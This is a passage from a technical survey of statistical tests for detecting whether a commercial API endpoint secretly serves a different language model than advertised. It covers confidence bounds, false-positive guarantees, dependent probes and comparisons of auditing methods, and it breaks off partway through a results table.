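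Mid-P and Jeffreys give smaller upper bounds than Clopper–Pearson, and both can be used one-sided. Mid-P includes only half the probability of the observed count. Jeffreys is a Bayesian method that updates a standard prior distribution for the rate with the data. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, argue that the Jeffreys limits approximate the mid-P ones, but Thulin points out an algebraic error in their derivation. The two methods nearly agree for three mismatches in 224 prompts but differ by more than a percentage point for none in 50.

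The 99% mid-P and Jeffreys bounds can both fall below the true mismatch rate more than 1% of the time. With 50 probes and a true rate of 7.6%, a self-test finds no mismatches 1.9% of the time, and the mid-P bound is then 7.53%, which is too low. At a true rate of 6.5%, the Jeffreys bound is too low 3.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues recommend modifying the Jeffreys method to use the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when the count is zero.

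Garthwaite and colleagues propose a standard weaker than guaranteed coverage but stricter than approximate coverage. Coverage follows a sawtooth pattern as the true rate changes, and they require the average coverage within each tooth to be at least the stated level. Mid-P meets this standard for samples of up to 200 at all the usual confidence levels. Garthwaite and colleagues also prove that no other nonrandomized method in a broad class has one-sided coverage closer to the stated level than mid-P does, whatever the true rate.

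*Blaker's interval* keeps the guarantee but inverts a single two-sided test. For each candidate rate, it takes the smaller of the two tail probabilities, each including the observed count, and adds the largest probability from the opposite tail that doesn't exceed it. The interval includes the rate if the total is above 1 − γ. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, explain that inverting one two-sided test is less conservative than inverting two one-sided tests at half the level each.

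For three mismatches in 224, Blaker's 99% interval has an upper limit of 4.76%, compared with 4.81% for the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. But the one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 4.41%, so an auditor who needs only an upper bound gains nothing from Blaker's method. Thulin notes that Blaker's method sometimes produces two separate intervals instead of one.

### Normal approximations on small evaluations

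Researchers who report error bars for language models most often use the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested how well it works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy and each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), they simulated 200 sets of right and wrong answers, or 80,000 evaluations in total. They then computed intervals for each evaluation by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

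Coverage of the normal intervals was well below the stated level on small sets and approached it as the sets grew. Coverage was also too low for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all possible scores. With three questions, half of the simulated models therefore get everything right or everything wrong, and for these the normal interval is a single point. Average coverage of a nominal 95% normal interval is about 50% with three questions and about 77% with ten.

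Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where normal intervals for some models collapsed to a point or extended outside the 0–100% range.

The Wald bound is less reliable for a mismatch rate than for a typical accuracy, because a mismatch rate is close to zero. If the true self-mismatch rate is 1.3%, a self-test on 224 probes has a 5.3% chance of showing no mismatches. The Wald bound is then zero, so a nominal 99% bound fails more than five times as often as it should. Larger samples don't reliably solve this. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval rises to 94.5% at 591 observations and drops to 79.2% at 592.

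Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval for a single model's score. The Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally likely before the data arrive. They consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative. Their main simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the distribution that the method assumes. When they drew accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide on the smallest sets, but this improved quickly with more data.

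For an upper bound on a mismatch rate, the choice between the Bayesian method and Clopper–Pearson hardly matters. The Bayesian bound is Beta⁻¹(γ; k + 1, n − k + 1), which is the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same number of mismatches and one extra probe. For three mismatches in 224 probes, the Bayesian bound is 4.40% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.41%. For none in 50, they are 8.63% and 8.80%. The two methods differ more at the lower end of an interval, which the auditor doesn't use. Wilson's bound is higher than both in these examples, so switching to it would make the audit more conservative.

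### Is the guarantee worth having?

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued in their 1998 article *Approximate Is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* that the excess coverage of Clopper–Pearson intervals makes them needlessly wide, and that a method whose coverage is usually close to the stated level serves researchers better. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on strict coverage. They add that better exact methods exist even in that case.

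This stems from a disagreement about what a confidence level should mean. A researcher who computes intervals for many different rates may care that, on average, 95% of them contain the true rate. Thulin explains that supporters of this view also point out that coverage is often lowest at rates near 0% or 100%, which may not interest anyone.

Two of the comments that *Statistical Science* printed with the article by Brown and colleagues defend the guarantee. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage and too little as equally bad. They also showed that some exact two-sided intervals are only slightly longer than the approximate ones, and are shorter at some rates.

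The guarantee is more valuable in an audit than in most research, because an auditor whose null bound is too low may accuse an honest reseller. Fang and colleagues treat the false-positive rate as their main safety measure for this reason. Good average coverage across many possible rates doesn't help a reseller whose model has a rate at which coverage is poor. Auditors also work with mismatch rates near 0%, where approximate methods are least reliable. For 250 observations and true rates between 1% and 99%, Thulin found that the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals fell as low as about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull.

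Better exact methods don't help here either, because they shorten two-sided intervals by dividing the error unequally between the two ends, and a one-sided bound has only one end. The auditor has to choose between Clopper–Pearson and a lower bound without guaranteed coverage.

With a few hundred probes, Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee raises the upper bound only slightly. For three mismatches in 224 probes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about a quarter of a percentage point above the mid-P bound. Thulin calculates that in large samples it exceeds the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2n) on average, which is also a quarter of a point for 200 probes. The choice matters more with 20 probes and no mismatches, where Clopper–Pearson gives 20.6% and mid-P gives 17.8%. A higher null bound makes substitutes harder to detect, so an auditor who can run only a few probes has a reason to consider mid-P.

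*Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) assessed 55 methods and reached a similar compromise. It recommends mid-P for nearly all purposes, but Clopper–Pearson for comparing an observed proportion with a theoretical one in a strictly controlled or heavily regulated setting, such as a clinical trial. An audit that could lead to a public accusation has similar stakes, although its null rate comes from a self-test rather than theory.

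The exact bound's guarantee holds only if the binomial model does, which is the best remaining argument for an approximate bound. Thulin notes that even a minimum-coverage guarantee is approximate when the model is known to be imperfect. If probes in the same batch tend to fail together, the true uncertainty could exceed the binomial calculation by more than a quarter of a point. That is a reason to check whether the probes are independent, but it doesn't favor a smaller bound, which would leave even less room for such errors.

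## Testing against the reference model's own inconsistency

The self-test gives the auditor a null bound, p0. KBF uses it as the null rate in the same one-sided binomial test as in the 20-probe example. Fang and colleagues apply the rule in five steps:

1. Freeze the probes and their recorded answers.
2. Query the reference again and count its mismatches among its valid answers.
3. Compute p0, the one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound for that count.
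4. Send the same probes to the suspect with the same settings, and count its mismatches, k, among its n valid answers.
5. Calculate P(X ≥ k), where X is binomial with n trials and rate p0. Report "different" if this p-value is below 0.05 and "same" otherwise.

"Same" is only a label for a count too low to reject.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had three mismatches in 224, so p0 is 4.41%. If a suspect sold as Sonnet also gives 224 valid answers, the p-values are:

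| Suspect's mismatches | Share of 224 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.53 |
| 14 | 6.3% | 0.12 |
| 15 | 6.7% | 0.073 |
| 16 | 7.1% | 0.041 |
| 17 | 7.6% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 8.9% | 0.002 |

The critical count is 16, more than five times the 3 mismatches in the self-test. A model with a true mismatch rate of 4.41% would produce 9.9 mismatches on average. The increase from 3 to 9.9 allows for the self-test having come out low by chance, and the increase from 9.9 to 16 allows for the audit having come out high by chance.

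### Why false positives stay below 6%

Suppose the suspect is honest and has the same true mismatch rate, θ, as the reference. Suppose also that the two runs are independent and the binomial model holds for both. A false positive can then happen in two ways.

The null bound may be below θ. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee limits the probability of this, δ, to 1%. In the worst case, the test always rejects when the bound is below θ.

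Otherwise, p0 is at or above θ. Let c be the critical count for that p0. The auditor chose c so that a suspect with a true mismatch rate of exactly p0 would reach it less than 5% of the time. Lowering the mismatch rate makes high counts rarer, so an honest suspect with rate θ also reaches c less than 5% of the time.

The false-positive probability is therefore at most δ + (1 − δ) × 0.05. With δ at its limit of 0.01, this is 0.0595. The proof also holds for a suspect whose rate is below θ.

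The actual false-positive rate is usually far below the 6% limit. If Sonnet's true inconsistency rate is the observed 1.3% and both runs have 224 probes, summing over every combination of self-test and audit counts gives a false-positive probability of about 0.02%. The limit assumes that a valid bound is barely above the true inconsistency rate, but most bounds are well above it.

Roger Berger and Dennis Boos published a general form of this argument in 1994, for tests whose p-value depends on an unknown quantity, like θ here. They find the largest p-value over a confidence set for the unknown, then add the probability that the set misses the true value. The traditional safe approach is to report the largest p-value over every possible value of the unknown. That would be useless in this audit, because a model with a mismatch rate of 100% would always produce n mismatches, which is at least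 as many as any observed count, so the largest p-value would always be 1.

In KBF, the confidence set contains all rates from zero to p0, and the p-value is largest at p0. KBF skips the final addition of 0.01, so its guarantee is 6% rather than 5%. An auditor who wants a 5% guarantee can add the 0.01 back. For Sonnet, a count of 16 then has a p-value of 0.051, and the critical count rises to 17. That seems a small increase for a guarantee that matches the stated significance level.

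Their version of the proof also doesn't require the self-test and the audit to be independent, because it adds the two error probabilities, 1% and 5%, which is valid however the runs are related. The probes within each run must still follow the binomial model.

### Treating the observed rate as exact

A simpler test would use the self-test's observed rate, 3/224, as the null rate. This would lower the critical count from 16 to 7 and catch many more substitutes, but the false-positive rate would not be 5%.

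If the true mismatch rate is 1.3% and both runs have 224 probes, this test wrongly rejects an honest endpoint about 13% of the time. Self-tests with zero or one mismatch cause more than three-quarters of these errors. After a self-test with no mismatches, the null rate is zero, so a single mismatch from the suspect is enough to reject it.

The self-test and the audit are both noisy, and the difference between two equally noisy counts has √2 times the standard deviation of one count. If a test allows for only one source of noise, its false-positive rate settles near 12% as both runs grow, so using more probes doesn't solve the problem.

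In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) encountered the zero-count problem in IRIS, an audit that asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings. A classifier scores how untypical each reply is of the advertised model, and replies that score above a threshold count as "tells". For each pairing of an advertised model with a substitute, they measured the tell rate in a set of genuine replies, then compared 80 new replies against that rate.

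The false-positive rate averaged 1.7% across 218 pairings but reached about 56% in the worst one. The high rates came from 22 pairings in which the genuine replies contained no tells, so the estimated honest rate was zero.

They then switched to an exact binomial test against a Clopper–Pearson bound, as in KBF but at 90% confidence. The share of pairings with a false-positive rate above 5% fell from 7.8% to 2.8%. The test also lost some power, with the average detection rate falling from 85% to 78% against an endpoint that secretly sent 30% of requests to another model.

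One pairing still had a false-positive rate of 39%. None of its calibration replies were tells, but 6.2% of the genuine replies in the separate audit set were. A confidence bound accounts for sampling error in the calibration count, but not for other differences between the two sets of replies.

The guarantee also applies only to a bound chosen in advance. In another experiment, Zhang, Zhang and Qin considered four thresholds for each pairing and used the one expected to give the shortest audit. The average false-positive rate was 1.3%, but the worst was 47.5%. Dividing the allowed error among the four thresholds reduced the worst rate to 16.8%. A KBF auditor would make a similar mistake by running several self-tests and keeping the one with the lowest bound.

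### Adding a fixed margin

Another option is to add a fixed number of percentage points to the observed self-mismatch rate. Fang and colleagues tried margins from one to ten points on the audits in their main experiment, which included 16 honest endpoints and 155 substitutions:

| Margin | Honest endpoints rejected (of 16) | Substitutions detected (of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 155 |
| 2–3 points | 1 | 155 |
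| 4–6 points | 0 | 155 |
| 7 points | 0 | 154 |
| 10 points | 0 | 145 |

Margins of four to six points made no errors on these audits, and neither did KBF's own rule. This is reassuring about KBF, since its success doesn't depend on a finely tuned cut-off. It is weaker evidence for using a five-point margin elsewhere, because nobody knew this range was best until the results were in.

A fixed margin also does not account for the number of probes. The next table shows how KBF's cut-off varies among three reference models. The mismatch counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming every probe gave a valid answer in both runs.

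| Reference | Self-test | p0 | Critical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 681 (4.3%) | 6.4% | 55 (8.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 224 (1.3%) | 4.4% | 16 (7.1%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 8 of 109 (7.3%) | 15.3% | 24 (22.0%) |

The critical rate is 3.8 percentage points above the self-mismatch rate for Opus, 5.8 for Sonnet and 14.7 for GPT-4.1-nano. If the observed self-mismatch rates are the true ones, an auditor who used a four-point margin for all three models would wrongly reject an honest GPT-4.1-nano endpoint about 12% of the time and an honest Opus endpoint about 0.01% of the time.

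The only substitution missed at seven points was Opus 4.6 served as Sonnet 4.6, which KBF's rule detected. The two models come from the same developer and give many of the same answers.

### Assuming a rate that nobody measured

Some audits take the null rate from the design of the test. The released version of IRIS sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from genuine replies, so about 5% of those replies exceed it and count as tells. It then treats 5% as the known tell rate of any honest endpoint and rejects the null hypothesis if the binomial p-value is below 0.01.

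Fang and colleagues ran this version on five providers that all served the genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Amazon Bedrock, 10 of 64 replies were tells, compared with 3.2 expected at the assumed rate. The p-value was 0.00124, so IRIS wrongly rejected the endpoint. KBF accepted all five providers, with mismatch rates between 5.75% and 6.44%.

They attribute the false rejection to ordinary differences between providers. That may be right, but uncertainty about the 5% rate could explain it alone. They calibrated the threshold on 120 genuine replies, of which about six would have been above it. The 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound for six in 120 is 11.7%. Ten tells in 64 have a p-value of about 0.21 when tested against that rate, so the endpoint passes easily.

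A broader result also suggested that the assumed rate was too low. When they used IRIS to compare each of the 16 models in the main experiment with itself, it rejected four. If each test had a false-positive rate of 1%, four or more rejections would occur in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 such experiments. Zhang, Zhang and Qin themselves found that IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, which suggests that its tell rate depends heavily on how a provider runs the model.

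An assumed rate is even riskier when the auditor promises a tiny false-positive probability. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a model's owner to show that someone has copied the model, which is usually an image classifier. The owner alters a set of images until the model's outputs on them encode a chosen pattern of 256 bits. A suspect model counts as a copy if it gets at most 80 bits wrong. The probability of a false alarm is below one in a billion, assuming an unrelated model gets each bit right independently with probability 1/2.

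If unrelated models instead got each bit wrong 45% of the time, the probability of a false alarm would be about five in a million, roughly 5,000 times higher. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, unrelated models got between 50% and 58% of bits wrong on average, so assuming 50% would, if anything, overstate the probability. None of the 144 comparisons with unrelated models produced a false alarm, but 144 comparisons are too few to confirm a rate of one in a billion. That figure depends almost entirely on the coin-flip assumption.

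### Comparing the two counts directly

The self-test and the audit each produce a mismatch count, and standard exact tests can check whether the two counts come from the same rate without needing a null bound. For example, such a test could compare three mismatches in 224 for the reference with ten in 224 for the suspect.

*Fisher's exact test* takes the total of 13 mismatches as given. If the two endpoints have the same mismatch rate, every way of choosing which 13 of the 448 answers are mismatches is equally likely. The p-value is the share of those choices that put ten or more in the suspect's run:

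P = Σⱼ₌₁₀¹³ C(224, j) × C(224, 13 − j) / C(448, 13) ≈ 0.044

The test conditions on the total to remove the unknown mismatch rate from the formula, but a small total allows only a few different p-values. With nine mismatches from the suspect, the p-value is 0.070, so the auditor can't get close to 5%.

*Barnard's test*, which George Barnard proposed in 1945, treats only the two sample sizes as fixed. In its usual modern form, it ranks every possible pair of counts by the difference between the two rates, divided by its estimated standard error. For every shared rate from 0% to 100%, it adds up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed one. It then reports the largest total.

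*Boschloo's test*, from 1970, does the same but ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so it rejects whenever Fisher's test does and in some other cases.

Both tests search over common rates that are very implausible given the data, such as 50% when only 13 of 448 answers are mismatches. Berger and Boos developed their method partly for comparing two proportions. It searches only a confidence interval for the common rate and adds the interval's error probability to the result, which can still give a smaller p-value.

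For a self-test with three mismatches in 224, the rules give these critical counts for the suspect:

| Rule | Critical count out of 224 |
|---|---|
| Observed rate treated as exact | 7 |
| Barnard | 9 |
| Fisher | 10 |
| Boschloo | 10 |
| KBF | 16 |
| KBF with 0.01 added to the p-value | 17 |

The two-sample tests reject at much lower counts than KBF while still keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%, because they combine the two sources of noise differently. With large runs of equal size, a two-sample test rejects when the rates differ by about 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.3 standard errors of a single rate. KBF allows 2.33 standard errors for the self-test and another 1.645 for the audit, or about 4.0 in total. This margin covers the case where the self-test rate is unusually low and the audit rate is unusually high at the same time.

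This caution reduces power against suspects that closely resemble the reference. After Sonnet's self-test, Fisher's test would detect a suspect with a true mismatch rate of 6% about 87% of the time, compared with about 27% for KBF. KBF's power rises to 94% at a true rate of 10%. Many substitutes have far higher rates. Each flagship reference in the main experiment, for example, disagreed with GPT-4.1-nano on 72% to 79% of its probes.

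KBF has less power, but it also rejects honest resellers less often. All three two-sample tests check whether the rates are equal, but an honest reseller may have a slightly higher rate than the reference because of different hardware or software. If an honest reseller's true rate were 2.7%, twice the rate in Sonnet's self-test, Fisher's test would reject it about 8% of the time and KBF about 0.04% of the time.

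However, KBF provides this tolerance by accident, and the tolerance shrinks as the probe set grows. With 5,000 probes and the same observed self-mismatch rate, KBF would reject that honest reseller more than 99% of the time. An auditor who wants to tolerate small differences in serving should choose a tolerance and add it explicitly to p0, so that it doesn't shrink as probes are added.

Another weakness of the two-sample tests is that they treat the two runs as separate samples, although the reference and the suspect answer the same probes. McNemar's test uses this pairing by comparing their answers probe by probe.

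### Sixteen endpoints

Fang and colleagues tested the rule on 16 commercial models (six flagship, five mid-range and five budget) from eight families. They accessed all of them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. For each model, they fixed the provider and turned off OpenRouter's automatic switching between providers. The probe sets ranged from 105 probes for Qwen3.5-9B to 681 for Claude Opus 4.6.

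The researchers sent every probe set to every model, for a total of 256 audits. In 16 of these, the suspect was the reference itself, queried again after the self-test. The other 240 were substitutions. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the served model came from the same price tier as the advertised one (70 pairs) or a lower tier (85 pairs).

KBF detected all 155, including 12 pairs from the same family (such as one Claude model served as another), which are usually the hardest to separate. It missed 13 of the 85 upgrades to a higher tier, and all 13 involved references with small probe sets.

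KBF rejected none of the 16 honest endpoints, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 6% would also reject none about 37% of the time. On the same 16 models, LLMmap, which matches an endpoint to the nearest model in a library, rejected five, and the distribution test by Gao and colleagues rejected one. Fang and colleagues had to adapt some of the rival methods to this task, and the developers of those methods might have set them up differently.

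In September 2026 they repeated enrollment, which consists of generating probes and running a self-test, for 28 models. Fifteen were from the original set, and 13 had come out since the first experiment, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The software was unchanged, and the new probe sets had between 149 and 557 probes. When they queried each model again, KBF rejected none of the 28. These retests add evidence about false positives but not about detection, because they compared each model only with itself.

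A verdict can depend on the probe set. Sonnet 4.6's higher self-mismatch rate on its 436 new probes gives a null bound of 9.7% and a critical count of 54 mismatches, or 12.4%. A suspect that mismatched on 10% of probes would have failed the March audit and passed the September one. However, the two audits used different probes, so a substitute might also mismatch more often on the new set.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), which comes from outside the KBF team, tests a reduced version of the method on long conversations in which a reseller serves the advertised model for the first four turns and then switches to a cheaper one. A model's answers can drift as a conversation grows, even when nobody has replaced it. KBF's rule flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of sessions with a substitute.

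Tian also tried a different cut-off on the same kind of probes, set to fail 5% of honest sessions in fresh conversations. In long conversations, this cut-off flagged 25% of honest sessions with Gemma and 11% with Qwen3, two open models. KBF's wider allowance covered most of the drift in long conversations. The method could not audit a third model, OLMo, because enrollment found only six facts that OLMo recalled consistently.

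## When probes are not independent or conditions change

KBF's 6% limit on false positives assumes that all probes have the same mismatch rate, that one answer doesn't affect another, and that an honest endpoint runs under the same conditions as the self-test. Real audits violate all three assumptions. The limit still holds when mismatch rates differ, but shared requests and changed conditions can make the test reject honest endpoints too often.

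### Probes with different mismatch rates

A model may repeat one boiling point every time and waver between two values for another. If the probes are independent but probe i has its own mismatch rate pᵢ, the total number of mismatches X follows the *Poisson binomial distribution*. Its mean is n × p̄, where p̄ is the average of the rates. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give its variance as

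Var(X) = n × p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term is the variance of a binomial count with rate p̄. The second is a sum of squares, so unequal rates can only reduce the variance. A probe that always matches or always mismatches adds nothing to the variance.

Two sets of 20 probes with an average mismatch rate of 0.2 both produce four mismatches on average, but the variance can differ. If every probe has a rate of 0.2, the variance is 3.2. If ten probes never mismatch and the other ten have a rate of 0.4, the variance is 2.4.

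| Mismatches | Probability with equal rates | Probability with unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.589 | 0.618 |
| 5 or more | 0.370 | 0.367 |
| 7 or more | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| 8 or more | 0.032 | 0.012 |

At the critical count of eight, the binomial calculation overstates the false-positive rate by a factor of more than two. Wassily Hoeffding proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956) that, for any set of rates, the binomial upper tail is at least as large as the true one at every count of n × p̄ + 1 or more. In the example, the result covers counts of five or more, and the table shows the inequality reversed at four. In any realistic audit, the critical count of a 5% test is far enough above the average for the result to apply.

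By the same theorem, unequal rates also make a self-test less likely to produce a misleadingly small number of mismatches, so the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the true average rate less often. Both steps of KBF's test therefore remain valid even if the auditor doesn't know the individual rates.

This reasoning requires the two averages to cover the same probes. In the screened set of 200, about a quarter of the probes were shaky, with a 30% mismatch rate, and the rest had a 1% rate, so the average was 8.6%. If the suspect's replies to 50 of the firm probes are unreadable, the average over the remaining 150 is 11.1%, although the model is the same. The auditor can avoid this by counting mismatches only on probes that have readable replies in both runs.

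### Answers that share a request

KBF sends probes in requests of ten, all from one subject. Suppose an honest endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers a request about boiling points in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. For a recorded answer of 126 °C, it returns 259, which is within the valid range, so the program scores a mismatch. The other nine answers in the request can fail in the same way.

Sonnet's critical count is 16 mismatches out of 224 probes. If one bad request produces 10 of them, only six more are needed from the other 214 probes, which happens about 7% of the time at a true mismatch rate of 1.3%. If two requests go wrong like this, there are 20 mismatches and the test always rejects the endpoint. If answers were independent, an endpoint that really serves Sonnet would almost never reach 16.

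Most dependence is milder than this. Statisticians measure it with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the correlation between the scores of two answers in the same request. It is 0 when the answers are independent and 1 when the answers in each request either all match or all mismatch. If the mismatch rate is 1.3% and ρ = 0.1, an answer has about an 11% chance of being a mismatch when another answer in the same request is one.

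To see the effect on the total, suppose each request contains m answers with mismatch rate p. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and two scores from the same request have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the request's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the requests are independent, the variance of the whole count grows by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the number of independent probes that would carry as much information. With ten answers per request and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 224 probes carry about as much information as 118 independent ones.

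The next table uses a normal approximation to show how this affects false positives in large runs. The fourth column is for a 5% test whose null rate is known and correct. The last column is for KBF's rule, with a self-test and an audit of equal size.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent probes (of 224) | False positives, known null rate | False positives, KBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 224 | 5% | 0.2% |
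| 0.05 | 1.45 | 154 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 118 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 69 | 18% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 41 | 24% | 12% |

KBF allows for chance twice, which leaves slack that mild dependence can use up before the false-positive rate passes 6%, at a ρ of about 0.25. But the proof of the 6% limit no longer applies once ρ is above zero. The normal approximation is also rough when there are only a few mismatches, as in Sonnet's self-test, and rare bad requests such as the one in Fahrenheit then matter more than an average correlation.

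Nobody has published a value of ρ for KBF. Fang and colleagues point to their retests of honest endpoints, which used the same ten-probe requests and produced no false positives in 16 trials and then none in another 28. This is evidence against frequent bad requests, but with no rejections in 44 trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is still 6.6%.

Three mismatches in a self-test are too few to give a useful estimate of ρ, but the auditor can check whether they fell in the same request. If 224 equally stable probes are sent ten to a request, three mismatches all land in the same request by chance only about once in 700 self-tests. Such a cluster wouldn't prove dependence, because each request covers one subject and the model may answer less consistently about drug half-lives than about release years. Mismatches would then cluster by request even if the answers were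 independent. Unequal rates like these are harmless, and an auditor who mistook them for dependence would widen the test unnecessarily. Repeating the same requests several times can distinguish the two, because unstable probes produce mismatches in many runs, while a disturbed request produces a group of mismatches in one run.

Bronder had a simpler version of the problem, with two responses to each of 256 prompts. The 33 unsupported answers came from 31 prompts, so two prompts failed both times. This gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.06 and, with two responses per prompt, a design effect of only 1.06. Bronder still reports results that count each prompt once where the difference could matter.

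### One probe per request, or one score per request

The direct remedy is to send each probe in its own request. Fang and colleagues tried this with conversational questions on five reference models. The test detected all ten substitutions and flagged none of the five honest endpoints. Sending probes separately takes ten times as many requests, and it doesn't remove every shared influence, since a fault at the provider can affect all requests sent in the same minute. Sending the probes in random order over several hours helps reduce such effects.

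An auditor who wants to keep the batches can treat the request as the unit of analysis, as Fang and colleagues do in a separate test for endpoints that substitute another model on only some requests. A simple version counts the requests that contain at least one mismatch. Suppose Sonnet's three mismatches fell in three of 23 requests. The 99% upper bound on the share of such requests is 37%, and the critical count is 13 of 23. The test remains valid however answers within a request affect each other. Differences in rates between requests only make it more conservative, by Hoeffding's theorem.

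The request-level test reduces the number of units from 224 to 23, but its power against a suspect with independent answers and a true mismatch rate of 10% is still about 86%, compared with 94% for the usual count. The test fails when the reference is unstable. GLM-4.7-Flash mismatches itself on 16.2% of probes, so about 83% of its honest requests would contain a mismatch, and a substitute's rate could not be much higher.

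### Honest endpoints with different settings

A reseller may put its own instructions in front of every prompt, raise the temperature or add retrieved documents, any of which can change the answers without changing the model. Fang and colleagues tested five reference models under six configurations. One had no added instructions and a temperature of zero. The other five gave the model a role, such as medical triage or customer support, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and two of these also added retrieved text. This gave 30 trials with an honest endpoint and 60 with a substitute.

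| Method | Honest endpoints flagged (of 30) | Substitutes detected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

ZeroPrint measures how strongly a model's replies change when a few words of the prompt change. Model Equality Testing, the distribution test by Gao and colleagues, detected every substitute, but it also flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints, so a flag from it is weak evidence that the model was substituted.

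The added instructions don't explain most of the rival methods' errors. With no instructions and a temperature of zero, Model Equality Testing already flagged four of the five honest endpoints, ZeroPrint four and LLMmap three. Model Equality Testing normally samples at a high temperature, and it had flagged only one of 16 honest endpoints when both sets of samples used the same settings. It tests whether two distributions of text are equal, and changing the temperature makes them unequal. Its rejections are therefore correct, but they don't show whether the endpoint is serving a different model, which is what the customer wants to know.

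KBF has an advantage here because it compares recalled numbers. An instruction to act as a compliance officer affects the wording of a reply more than it affects a recalled number such as a boiling point, and the stability filter has already removed probes whose answers changed at temperature 0.7. However, the 30 trials are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be, because they reuse five models and five null bounds.

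Fang and colleagues also ran all 16 models under five further configurations, including prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. KBF flagged two of these 80 honest trials, both with GLM-4.7-Flash. That model's critical rate is about 26% according to its published self-test, so its mismatch rate must have reached at least that level in both trials. In a smaller test, they ran the probes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside each of two coding agents, one of which adds about 30 kilobytes of its own instructions. KBF accepted all four combinations, and mismatch rates were about 5% in the agent with the long instructions.

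They also list GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1.0 as a false rejection, with a mismatch rate of 18.5%. Their published counts imply a critical rate of about 22% for that model, so it is unclear whether the test rejected it.

Added instructions cause more false alarms in audits based on free text. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that when providers inserted their own system prompts, Model Equality Testing flagged 67% of honest endpoints and a test based on ranking replies flagged 53%. The paper's own audit, which compares the tools a model chooses to call, flagged 7%.

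### A null hypothesis with many honest versions

If an honest reseller may choose among many settings, "the suspect is honest" is a *composite null hypothesis*, meaning that it covers a set of possible behaviors. The 20-probe test already had one, since it allowed every mismatch rate up to 0.2. The *size* of a test is its largest false-positive probability anywhere in the null hypothesis, and a valid 5% test needs a size of at most 5%. An average false-positive probability of 5% over honest settings isn't enough, because a reseller whose setting triggers a false alarm isn't helped by the lower risk at other settings.

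Acharyya and colleagues build such a test for harmless rewordings of a question. They estimate how often a model answers yes to each of several rewordings, and reject only if the rate for a new question is far from every one of these rates. They note that the test can miss a real difference if one noisy estimate happens to land near the new rate, which becomes more likely as the number of rewordings grows.

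Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, apply the idea to model substitution. Their audit is for open models, which the auditor can also run locally. It works in four steps:

1. Score each reply by how surprising its tokens are to the local copy, compared with what that copy would typically produce.
2. Find the temperature at which these scores average out to zero, which removes shifts that affect all replies together.
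3. Count the replies that still look highly atypical.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, they generate replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, number format, system prompt and penalty for repeated words. For each configuration they simulate 2,000 honest audits and find the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles, so no configuration on the list should cause false alarms more than 5% of the time.

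They tested it on 26 real endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The endpoints used ordinary settings that the auditor didn't know. Each audit used 200 replies. The last column shows how often the audit caught an endpoint that secretly sent 10% of its requests to a closely related model.

| Model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
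| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
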